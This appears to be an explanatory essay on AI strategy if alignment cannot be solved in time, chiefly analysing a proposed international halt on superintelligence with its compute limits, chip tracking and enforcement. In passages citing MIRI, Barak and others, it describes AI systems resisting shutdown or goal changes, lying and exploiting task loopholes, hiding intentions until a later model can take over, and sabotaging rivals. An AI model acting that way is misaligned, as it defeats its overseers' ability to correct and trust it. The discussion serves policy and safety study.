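# AI strategy if alignment is very hard or cannot be solved in time

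## What it means for alignment to be too hard, and what follows for strategy

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Some people who study the problem expect that it will still be unsolved when someone can build superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. These alignment pessimists have proposed an international halt to ASI development, a permanent ban, raising human intelligence first, building only narrow or goal-free systems, and using one powerful AI to stop everyone else from building ASI. The proposals differ largely because their supporters expect alignment to fail for different reasons.

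### How developers make an AI system, and why its goals are hard to set

Programmers write a procedure for training a modern AI system, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run this procedure on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The procedure gives the network an example or a task, scores the result, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), such systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal.

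Researchers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 127 years to do that, so developers run thousands of chips side by side, and several plans for stopping superintelligence begin with counting chips. The number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling because better methods reduce the computation it requires. This is usually called algorithmic progress.

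*The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that also employs Scher and his co-authors, describes AI systems as "grown" rather than designed. MIRI's researchers worry that training rewards behaviour without determining what produces it. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured only passing on genes but produced humans who like sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Similarly, an AI system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

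An unintended goal matters most in an agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps to bring about an outcome. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it, but it keeps trying to win. MIRI expects any AI that can complete a long project in unpredictable conditions to show some of the same persistence. Such a system would treat a person who wants to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle.

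Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably come before superintelligence, but the interval could be short. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems do AI research themselves, they might produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

### Three kinds of pessimism

MIRI's researchers think alignment is solvable, but not soon. They expect that AI can in principle be built without the defects they describe, and they call this a long-term hope. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, point to failures on much easier problems: users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to rule out, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it.

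Another view is that alignment is impossible in principle, so no amount of research would keep a far more capable system pursuing the goals people want. In that case, waiting to build such a system would help only if people never built it.

Someone who thinks the technical problem is quite tractable can also be pessimistic, because they expect somebody to skip the work. *Success without dignity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a "deployment problem", in which somebody may release irrecoverably dangerous systems even though the technology for safe ones exists. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, and report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would go on without him. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose, because four of those apparently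 caught in the arms race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk.

People combine these views. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard", a complaint about both difficulty and will. The views are still worth separating because they support different strategies.

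| Strategy | Solvable, but not in time | Impossible in principle | Solvable, but competitors skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (no fixed end date) | Yes, to give research its time | Only as a step to prohibition | Yes, if it binds every developer |
| Permanent prohibition | No, a halt is enough | Yes | No, common safety rules are enough |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Yes, to get better researchers | Little | Little |
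| Narrow AI (one domain) or non-agentic AI (no goals, no actions) | Yes, in the meantime | Yes, for good | Only if competitors accept the same limits |
| Pivotal act (using a powerful AI to end the danger from others) | Only if a weaker AI suffices | No, if it takes a superintelligence | Yes, to stop the careless |
| Controlled development (slow, under government control) | Disputed | No | Yes, it removes the race |

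People who disagree about whether alignment is possible at all can sign the same treaty, and their disagreement may not come up until someone asks when the treaty should end.

### Why the first attempt would have to succeed

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the best-known case for pessimism about time in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*, they say that aligning a superintelligence means getting useful work out of it reliably and without a catastrophe. They don't require it to share every human value. They claim that engineers have to succeed at this on the first attempt.

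Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into Before and After. After begins when some AI, or group of AIs, is strong enough to kill everybody or to resist people who want to change its goals. Engineers can run survivable tests only in Before, but the results have to hold in After, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book, gives the example of testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good conduct among them is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

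An engineer might try to get around this problem by building a simulation in which the AI believes it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the test is only as reliable as the engineer's theory for judging whether the simulation resembles the real situation, and that theory is also untested. They add that the AI will change between the test and the real situation, or build successors that work differently inside. They grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they couldn't reproduce, as with space probes, but those engineers had strong predictive theories and AI researchers do not.

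The best objection I would put beside this belongs to Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak agrees that good intentions and markets will not make AI safe, but disputes that there is any single threshold. Capabilities have grown continuously, and unevenly across skills. Many possible failures are worse than an AI being tricked into leaking private data but fall short of killing everyone, and people can learn from them. Barak pictures a sequence of models M_1, M_2 and so on, each slightly more capable than the last and given more responsibility, like an intern who becomes an employee and then a manager. For disaster to come without warning, some model M_n would have to acquire hidden goals, care about nothing short of takeover, identify with later models, and wait until M_{n+k} could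 act. It would have to hide all this perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds highly unlikely. If people do fail, he expects that they will have missed many chances to succeed.

In the discussion of Barak's non-review, Yudkowsky replied, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Another participant gave a more specific version of the problem. Suppose that AIs above capability level X can reliably conceal their intentions, that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y, and that each AI is content to leave takeover to a later one. Researchers could then catch and study only the clumsy deceivers below X. A third participant countered that a new environment may be similar to the old one in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

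So the dispute is about how much people can learn before the first critical try. Yudkowsky restated his case in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), and the discussion there centred on an old complaint by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that Yudkowsky moves from "there is one critical try" to "there is nothing to learn beforehand". His defenders replied that the question had always been whether people learn enough. That seems a fair reading, but it means the first-attempt argument establishes that there is a danger without establishing how large it is. MIRI's own estimate, a chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, requires further premises about how badly training instils goals.

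Barak's position also has a gap, because warnings help only if developers have time to act on them and fix the underlying problem, not just the symptom. The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticised the book, expects progress to speed up. His best guess, given in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, is that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one. Barak's long road would take much less time at that speed. The exact probability may also matter less for strategy than the intensity of the debate suggests. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

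### Why a ban might have to come before any safe project

Connor Leahy argued in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026) that even with a workable alignment method, a project that simply set out to build safe superintelligence would still be dangerous. Building a controllable superintelligence requires learning a great deal about how intelligence works and how to make it, while building an uncontrolled one requires only the part of that knowledge that doesn't concern control. A project working towards the safe system therefore passes through a stage at which it could build the unsafe one. At that stage, a careless experiment, a departing employee or a rival who reads the project's papers is enough to cause a catastrophe.

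Leahy sees three possible solutions: extreme secrecy, a line of research that shares nothing with the ordinary route to superintelligence, or a global ban with powerful enforcement. He knows of no project that has an answer to the problem, and concludes that the ban must be in place before anyone starts. He thinks the ban should be on superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a moratorium on new American data centres because people could still build dangerous AI under it.

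This argument depends on the premise that an unsafe AI is much easier to build than a safe one. One critic of the post rejected that premise, arguing that an AI is useless until its makers can direct it. The critic's example was that GPT-3.5 was not vastly more intelligent than GPT-3, but training on human feedback made it vastly more useful. This is a good reason to expect companies to pay for obedient behaviour, but a weaker reason to expect the AI's underlying goals to be obedient, because a system that behaved well only to gain power would look just as useful until it had that power.

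Barak's own reply to Leahy is that unsafe superintelligence may well appear, but humanity can survive it as long as aligned systems hold the great majority of the computing power. He makes this argument in the last of his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), using North Korea as an example. Its estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs might have let it rule the world two centuries ago, but today it is a poor pariah, because the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. His essay has no symbols, but the argument can be written as an inequality. If attackers have an amount A of computing power, and each unit of attack takes k units of defence to stop, then defenders with an amount D are safe while D > kA. Barak claims that k is finite and that D can be made large enough. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*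 adds a reason to expect a large D, which is that customers want obedient AIs, so obedient AIs will use most of the world's computation.

In the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, Barak suggested that 5,000 biologists working on defence would have a good chance against 50 working on attack, a ratio (k) of 100. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people might win a war against a rogue AI, but thought k could be well over 100 for some biological weapons. Even if k is 100, the defenders need just over 99% of the two sides' combined computing power. Barak accepts that their lead has to be overwhelming, like the United States' lead over North Korea rather than its lead over Russia.

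This is a serious answer to a thief or defector, who may have the method but will have few chips. It is a poor answer if the misaligned system belongs to the leading developer, because that system is already running on the world's largest stock of chips, and other companies that used similar training methods may have made the same mistake. One of Leahy's defenders described what would have to go right if the unsafe system came first. It would have to be slow to establish dominance and fail to sabotage its rivals, and somebody would have to use the remaining time to build, under pressure, a safe system stronger than the unsafe one had become.

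Most computing power can be aligned only if the main developers have solved alignment. Barak's picture therefore offers a real alternative to a ban for someone who fears only that a few competitors will skip the work, but it offers nothing to someone who thines nobody will have solved the problem in time. In his blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak himself still includes catastrophic misalignment and loss of control among the ways things could go wrong.

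### What a delay has to achieve

Anyone who concludes that a delay is needed has to show that it would last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher estimates that racing ahead and then using the lead to work on safety would provide only a couple of months. A global agreement could last longer, but a 2026 essay in Persuasion warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips might let projects too small to monitor build superintelligence.

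Something also has to improve during the delay, or the world will face the same danger later. The main candidate is alignment research. One respondent to Leahy said a ban should provide time to write the textbook on safe superintelligence, until building the safe kind is about as easy as building the unsafe kind. The respondent would have liked thirty years of work on systems about as capable as today's before anyone went further. Another replied that nobody can tell how large the gap in difficulty is, so nobody would know when to stop waiting. The researchers themselves could improve instead, or governments could get better at holding one another to an agreement. If alignment is impossible in principle, no research will make superintelligence safe, and the delay must be permanent.

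The two requirements can also conflict. If Leahy is right that knowledge of safe superintelligence includes most of what one needs to build the unsafe kind, then some of the research that would justify a halt also makes the halt harder to maintain.

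## How an international halt would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most detailed plan for a halt, a draft agreement in fifteen articles with notes on each. The agreement would cap the size of training runs and, because algorithmic progress would otherwise continue, also prohibit research that makes training more efficient. Most of the other articles are meant to let governments that distrust each other check that both rules are being followed.

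For legal purposes, the agreement defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can prove beforehand that a project would produce such a system, so the drafters added a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build one. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as medicine or self-driving cars, sometimes with permission to exceed the limits.

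### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, and every new decision would need the consent of both. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. Its Director-General could change the limits on training, chips and research immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Other countries that joined the agreement would have to follow the rules but would have no vote unless the council made them members.

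An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with a council that would decide by majority vote. The council's fifteen members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The later version leaves most of the checking to the American and Chinese intelligence services and requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both.

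This change weakens challenge inspections, which a country can request if it suspects another of hiding a data centre. If the council agrees to the request, the host has 24 hours to open the site. The earlier draft let a majority of the council order an inspection, but the later one requires unanimity, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the two countries most able to cheat would have to rely mainly on spying to check each other's compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a possible remedy, which is to have searches approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has consented to in advance.

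### The limits on training

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model began to show worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without telling anybody.

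Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't take back published weights, but they can try to prevent people from improving the models much, so the agreement would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limits on what an AI can do would be preferable to limits on training FLOP, but that nobody can know a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate FLOP before a run begins, and an inspector can check the figure from outside. However, FLOP is only a rough guide to danger because algorithms and training data improve.

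The limits are also strict. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as a possible systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP or more, and California's SB 53 uses the term "frontier model" for those at 10^26 or more.

### What sixteen chips can do

Limits on training are hard to enforce unless someone monitors the chips. The agreement measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used NVIDIA AI chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, though a well-funded university laboratory might. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other, or work on the same task, so an owner couldn't avoid the rule by spreading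 a cluster over several rooms.

The two sets of limits fit together, as a short calculation shows:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI training, and a well-run training job uses about half of that. Sixteen chips therefore deliver 16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days, and 10^24 FLOP in about 2 years. The table shows Scher and colleagues' figures for clusters of other sizes and their timetable for finding each kind of cluster. Their figures assume a slightly lower chip speed.

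| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The 16-chip limit makes the banned range impractical to reach outside monitored sites, but it does much less to prevent unapproved work in the range that requires permission. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in a week and reach 10^23, the most anyone may use to improve an older model, in about ten weeks. Only the law and the risk of exposure would deter them. A data centre with 100,000 chips could cross the threshold for the absolute ban in an afternoon. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent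 to prevent this, so the agreement requires continuous on-site monitoring.

One critic objected that the limits are far too low. The largest known training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 chips nearly 2,000 years at the slower speed the critic assumed. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the critic proposed allowing 64 chips. Even with methods ten times more efficient than today's, 64 chips would need about fifty years to match those runs.

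The drafters replied that they want a lower ceiling, with every new model at or below 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the computation in the critic's example. At the higher speed, 64 chips would reach that limit in six months. Allowing for only a tenfold improvement in methods is also too little for a halt that might last decades. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling threefold each year, or about tenfold every two years.

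MIRI's broader defence is that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires, so it is safer to stop early. The drafters also expected any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and expected that by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

This is a good argument for a low limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 10^24. The drafters describe the number as a gamble that existing methods cannot produce superintelligence with that much computation. Another critic raised the opposite worry, that if 10^20 FLOP were enough to produce it, a single H100 could do the work in little more than a day, and no government could enforce a limit that low. The plan works only if the dangerous amount of computation is well above what a person can hide. Even the present limit is hard to enforce, and MIRI concedes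 that probably nobody could reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. An earlier draft, which Scher presented in August 2025 in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, set the limit at eight chips.

### Finding the chips

Large data centres are easy to find. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a hundred thousand of them use as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines and substations and detect the waste heat. A government might disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips.

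Smaller clusters would require domestic police work. Governments could make owners report their chips, compare the reports with sales records, buy chips from willing sellers, and run sting operations against smugglers. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few very large sites, so most could come under monitoring within days, but the rest would take much longer. The agreement's text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the drafters' timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

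Owners could keep their chips. The biggest data centres would stay where they are and be open to inspectors. Owners of clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips would have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

Smuggling makes the starting inventory uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a government secretly gathered even 100,000 of these chips in one place, it would have the cluster in the top row of the table. The drafters therefore reject the easier option of tracking only new chips. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

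New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs. Scher guessed in the 2025 talk that about three factories produce the crucial component. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and the council could limit annual production so that no country builds a stockpile.

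Export controls would normally forbid sales of AI chips and the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement, so access to chips is the main reward for joining. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but buying the machines would need the council's unanimous approval. The drafters worry more about the machines because a chip lasts only a few years, while a country that acquired a factory could leave the agreement and keep producing chips.

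### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips are doing. The agreement allows inference (running a finished model) and restricts training. With 2025 methods, the two look different from outside because thousands of chips training a model together constantly send each other updates to its weights, while chips answering users' questions can work in small groups with little contact. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips enough to make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. They could also monitor power use and repeat a sample of the declared computations elsewhere to see whether the results match.

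None of this technology is mature. The best solution would be a chip that securely reported its own activity, but Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop one that could resist tampering by a capable government that owns it. Until then, they would rely on people and cameras at the site and switch off any chips that nobody can verify. Slowing the connections between chips would no longer prevent large training runs if researchers learned to train large models across weakly connected computers, which is one reason the agreement also restricts research.

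### Restricting research

The agreement would cover four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites or under the computing limits, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. The technical body would decide which projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. The agreement would also ban funding, teaching or publishing research that must stop.

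Counting chips is a poor way to enforce this. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett, a co-author of the agreement, examined the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the number the agreement lets anyone keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know which ones work at scale need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

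Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people worldwide whose work could matter. Most of them would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls that figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 measures to catch the remainder. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work rank first for secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also ask people who used to do the forbidden research what they have done since, with an official from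 their own country present to prevent abuse. Lie detectors rank near the bottom for secret projects because scientists have not shown that they work, although a suspicious result might justify a closer look.

At known companies, an AI could read all the code and alert inspectors only when it found a new training method, so that they wouldn't see the company's other secrets. Somebody would have to make sure that this AI always runs and that nobody can trick it. Human auditors could also work inside the company full time, like the government inspectors stationed at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

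The technical body would also keep a list of approved methods, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. Inspectors would compare the code for each run with the list. A secret laboratory that discovered a much better method would expose itself if it tried to use the method on a large monitored cluster. Scher regards this as one of the most valuable checks, because it keeps illegal methods off most of the world's computing power. The laboratory could still use the method on chips of its own that nobody has found.

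Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. For now, a secret project needs both chips and rare human experts, who may talk, defect or arouse suspicion when they leave their jobs. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. This seems to me the plan's most serious technical weakness, because the easiest measures to introduce depend on having people to question.

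The scope of the ban is also still undefined. Scher deliberately does not address which research governments should prohibit. The 2025 agreement refers to work that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and leaves a division of the technical body to decide what that means. One of the drafters has acknowledged that they don't yet have good answers about the details. For example, better training data can improve a model just as a better algorithm can, but inspectors would struggle to say which improvements to data are illegal. Scher does give one example of a rule specific enough to check, a 5% limit on the share of computer code in a model's training data. Penalties are also undecided, though Scher thinks they could include prison.

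### When a country breaks the rules

A country that suspected another of a violation would first ask it for an explanation. The suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the council could demand more monitoring, require the suspected country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas.

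As a last resort, the agreement would permit Protective Actions, meaning cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips, or military strikes on its facilities. Members could take these against countries that never signed. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not use the attack to gain territory or replace a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. They acknowledge that parts of their system could also serve authoritarian governments.

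A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and could still face Protective Actions after leaving. The equipment requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher agreement that would destroy existing chips and the factories that make them. This would lengthen the breakout time (how long a state that leaves or breaks the agreement would need to build the forbidden system), perhaps to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. As a result, a government that expelled the inspectors would already have everything in the top row of the table, and the others would have little time to respond.

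### Getting into a halt, and out of it

The drafters don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems every year and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The ban would take effect in the fourth stage. The fifth stage would be for solving alignment and other problems, such as mass unemployment and concentration of power, and the world would build superintelligence in the sixth.

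The first three stages would not stop anyone from training a larger model. In its *Summary* of the agreement, MIRI says that an alarming crisis or near miss could prompt governments to act quickly. If adoption is gradual instead, Scher said in the talk, chips spread, AI systems take over more of the research, and a government that knows inspectors are coming next year has time to build a secret data centre before they arrive.

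Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over many years, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should be able to prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A single, globally monitored project should also be in place to build the new AI carefully.

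These conditions appear in the drafters' explanation of the agreement and are not binding. The agreement has no end date, and the council can amend it whenever all its members agree. The drafters see this unanimity requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, and it does prevent either the United States or China from relaxing them alone. But as long as the council has two members, the two countries could agree to end the halt the day after it began, even if nobody had solved alignment.

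### A fixed term, and other designs

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls first for countries to immediately introduce laws and institutions aimed at preventing superintelligence for twenty years. The second phase would build an international system of oversight strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer powerful AI that stays under human control. Governments can plan around twenty years more easily than around a halt of unknown length, but if alignment has not been solved by then, they would have to negotiate an extension just as the original commitment ran out.

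ControlAI had already proposed a worldwide cap on training computation. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combined the cap with safety evaluations and a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would bring advanced AI under democratic oversight. Scher and colleagues mention a joint project only as something to set up before the halt ends.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a much milder treaty. It also sets a computing threshold, but crossing the threshold triggers audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, under a network of national AI safety institutes. Such a treaty would suit someone who thinks that safe methods exist but careless companies might not use them. An alignment pessimist would object that nobody has such methods and that the auditors don't know how to recognise a safe superintelligence.

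## How long a halt could hold

Limits on training work only while building superintelligence takes far more computing power than anyone can hide. Nobody knows how large that margin is, but it would shrink as methods and chips improved, and a single breakthrough could eliminate it. A government could also secretly violate the agreement or withdraw from it.

### How fast the margin shrinks

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a safety margin of size M lasts

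years = log M ÷ log g

Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much computation as anyone can secretly carry out. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, that margin will be gone in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). Making the limits a hundred times stricter would raise the margin to 10,000 but add only about four years.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and Ho now thinks it is too low. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for the research group Epoch AI, he puts the fall at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The new figure covers the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out. Ho also thinks better training data may account for most of the gain. He calls the evidence shoddy, because companies rarely publish how much computation they use and few benchmarks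 stay useful for long. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by subjectively weighting several capability levels.

These high estimates measure catch-up, meaning how cheaply later developers can match an existing capability. One way to catch up is distillation, training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Ho points out that this makes existing abilities cheaper without creating new ones. During a halt there would be no superintelligence to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the margin would shrink. They are a better guide to how soon small groups could reproduce today's best models.

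A cap on training might slow the search for better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed. A 2024 study had implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from a few methods that help more as training runs grow, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The largest models in their experiments had only 29 million weights, so the result for large models is a long extrapolation.

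Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this finding to a halt. By this reckoning, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every seven months. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would hold better than Scher and colleagues assumed, so the case for banning research is weaker. But the cap Scher and colleagues propose is 10^24 FLOP, a million times higher than the one in this calculation, and researchers could see much of a new method's advantage at that scale without breaking the rules.

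Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less hopeful about caps because half of the 36 innovations he catalogued needed little computation. But his count gives every innovation equal weight, and a few of them may provide most of the benefit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review that found the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. Together, these studies suggest that small hidden laboratories would keep finding minor improvements but struggle to find major ones.

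With better chips, a secret project needs the same FLOP but less money, space and electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a current rate of 1.37-fold. After consulting the agreement's drafters, he assumes that under the halt methods would still improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%. So even people who favour the research ban expect it only to slow progress.

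| Assumption | Yearly gain | How long a hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60× | 1.1 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2 years |
| 2024 estimate, with today's progress in chips | 4.1× | 3.3 years |
| 2024 estimate alone | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Forethought, with training held at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 7.2 years |
| Rahman, methods and chips under a halt | 1.6× | 10 years |

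Governments could lower the limits as methods improved, but only up to a point. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

### Breakthroughs and scattered chips

The computation needed for training sometimes falls suddenly, which would give governments less warning than a steady decline. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside deep learning, the neural-network method behind current systems, might need so few chips that the training limits would be useless.

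Reasoning models are a milder example, because they become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, so a limit on training restricts only part of their ability. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a dangerous amount of this computation might still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

Training spread over many sites is a more immediate problem. The calculation that sixteen chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes that their owner has only one such cluster. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could already exceed every existing or proposed training limit by using many sites too small to require registration, though at greater cost than in one data centre. He recommends that governments also register clusters by their memory, track chips individually and reward whistleblowers, and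 he thinks that together these measures would make such projects detectable again. The 2026 study *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests, however, that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

### Secret projects and open defection

Governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips before it begins. They may also bar inspectors from military data centres, which would make it hard for even an honest government to prove that it was hiding nothing, as Barnett notes.

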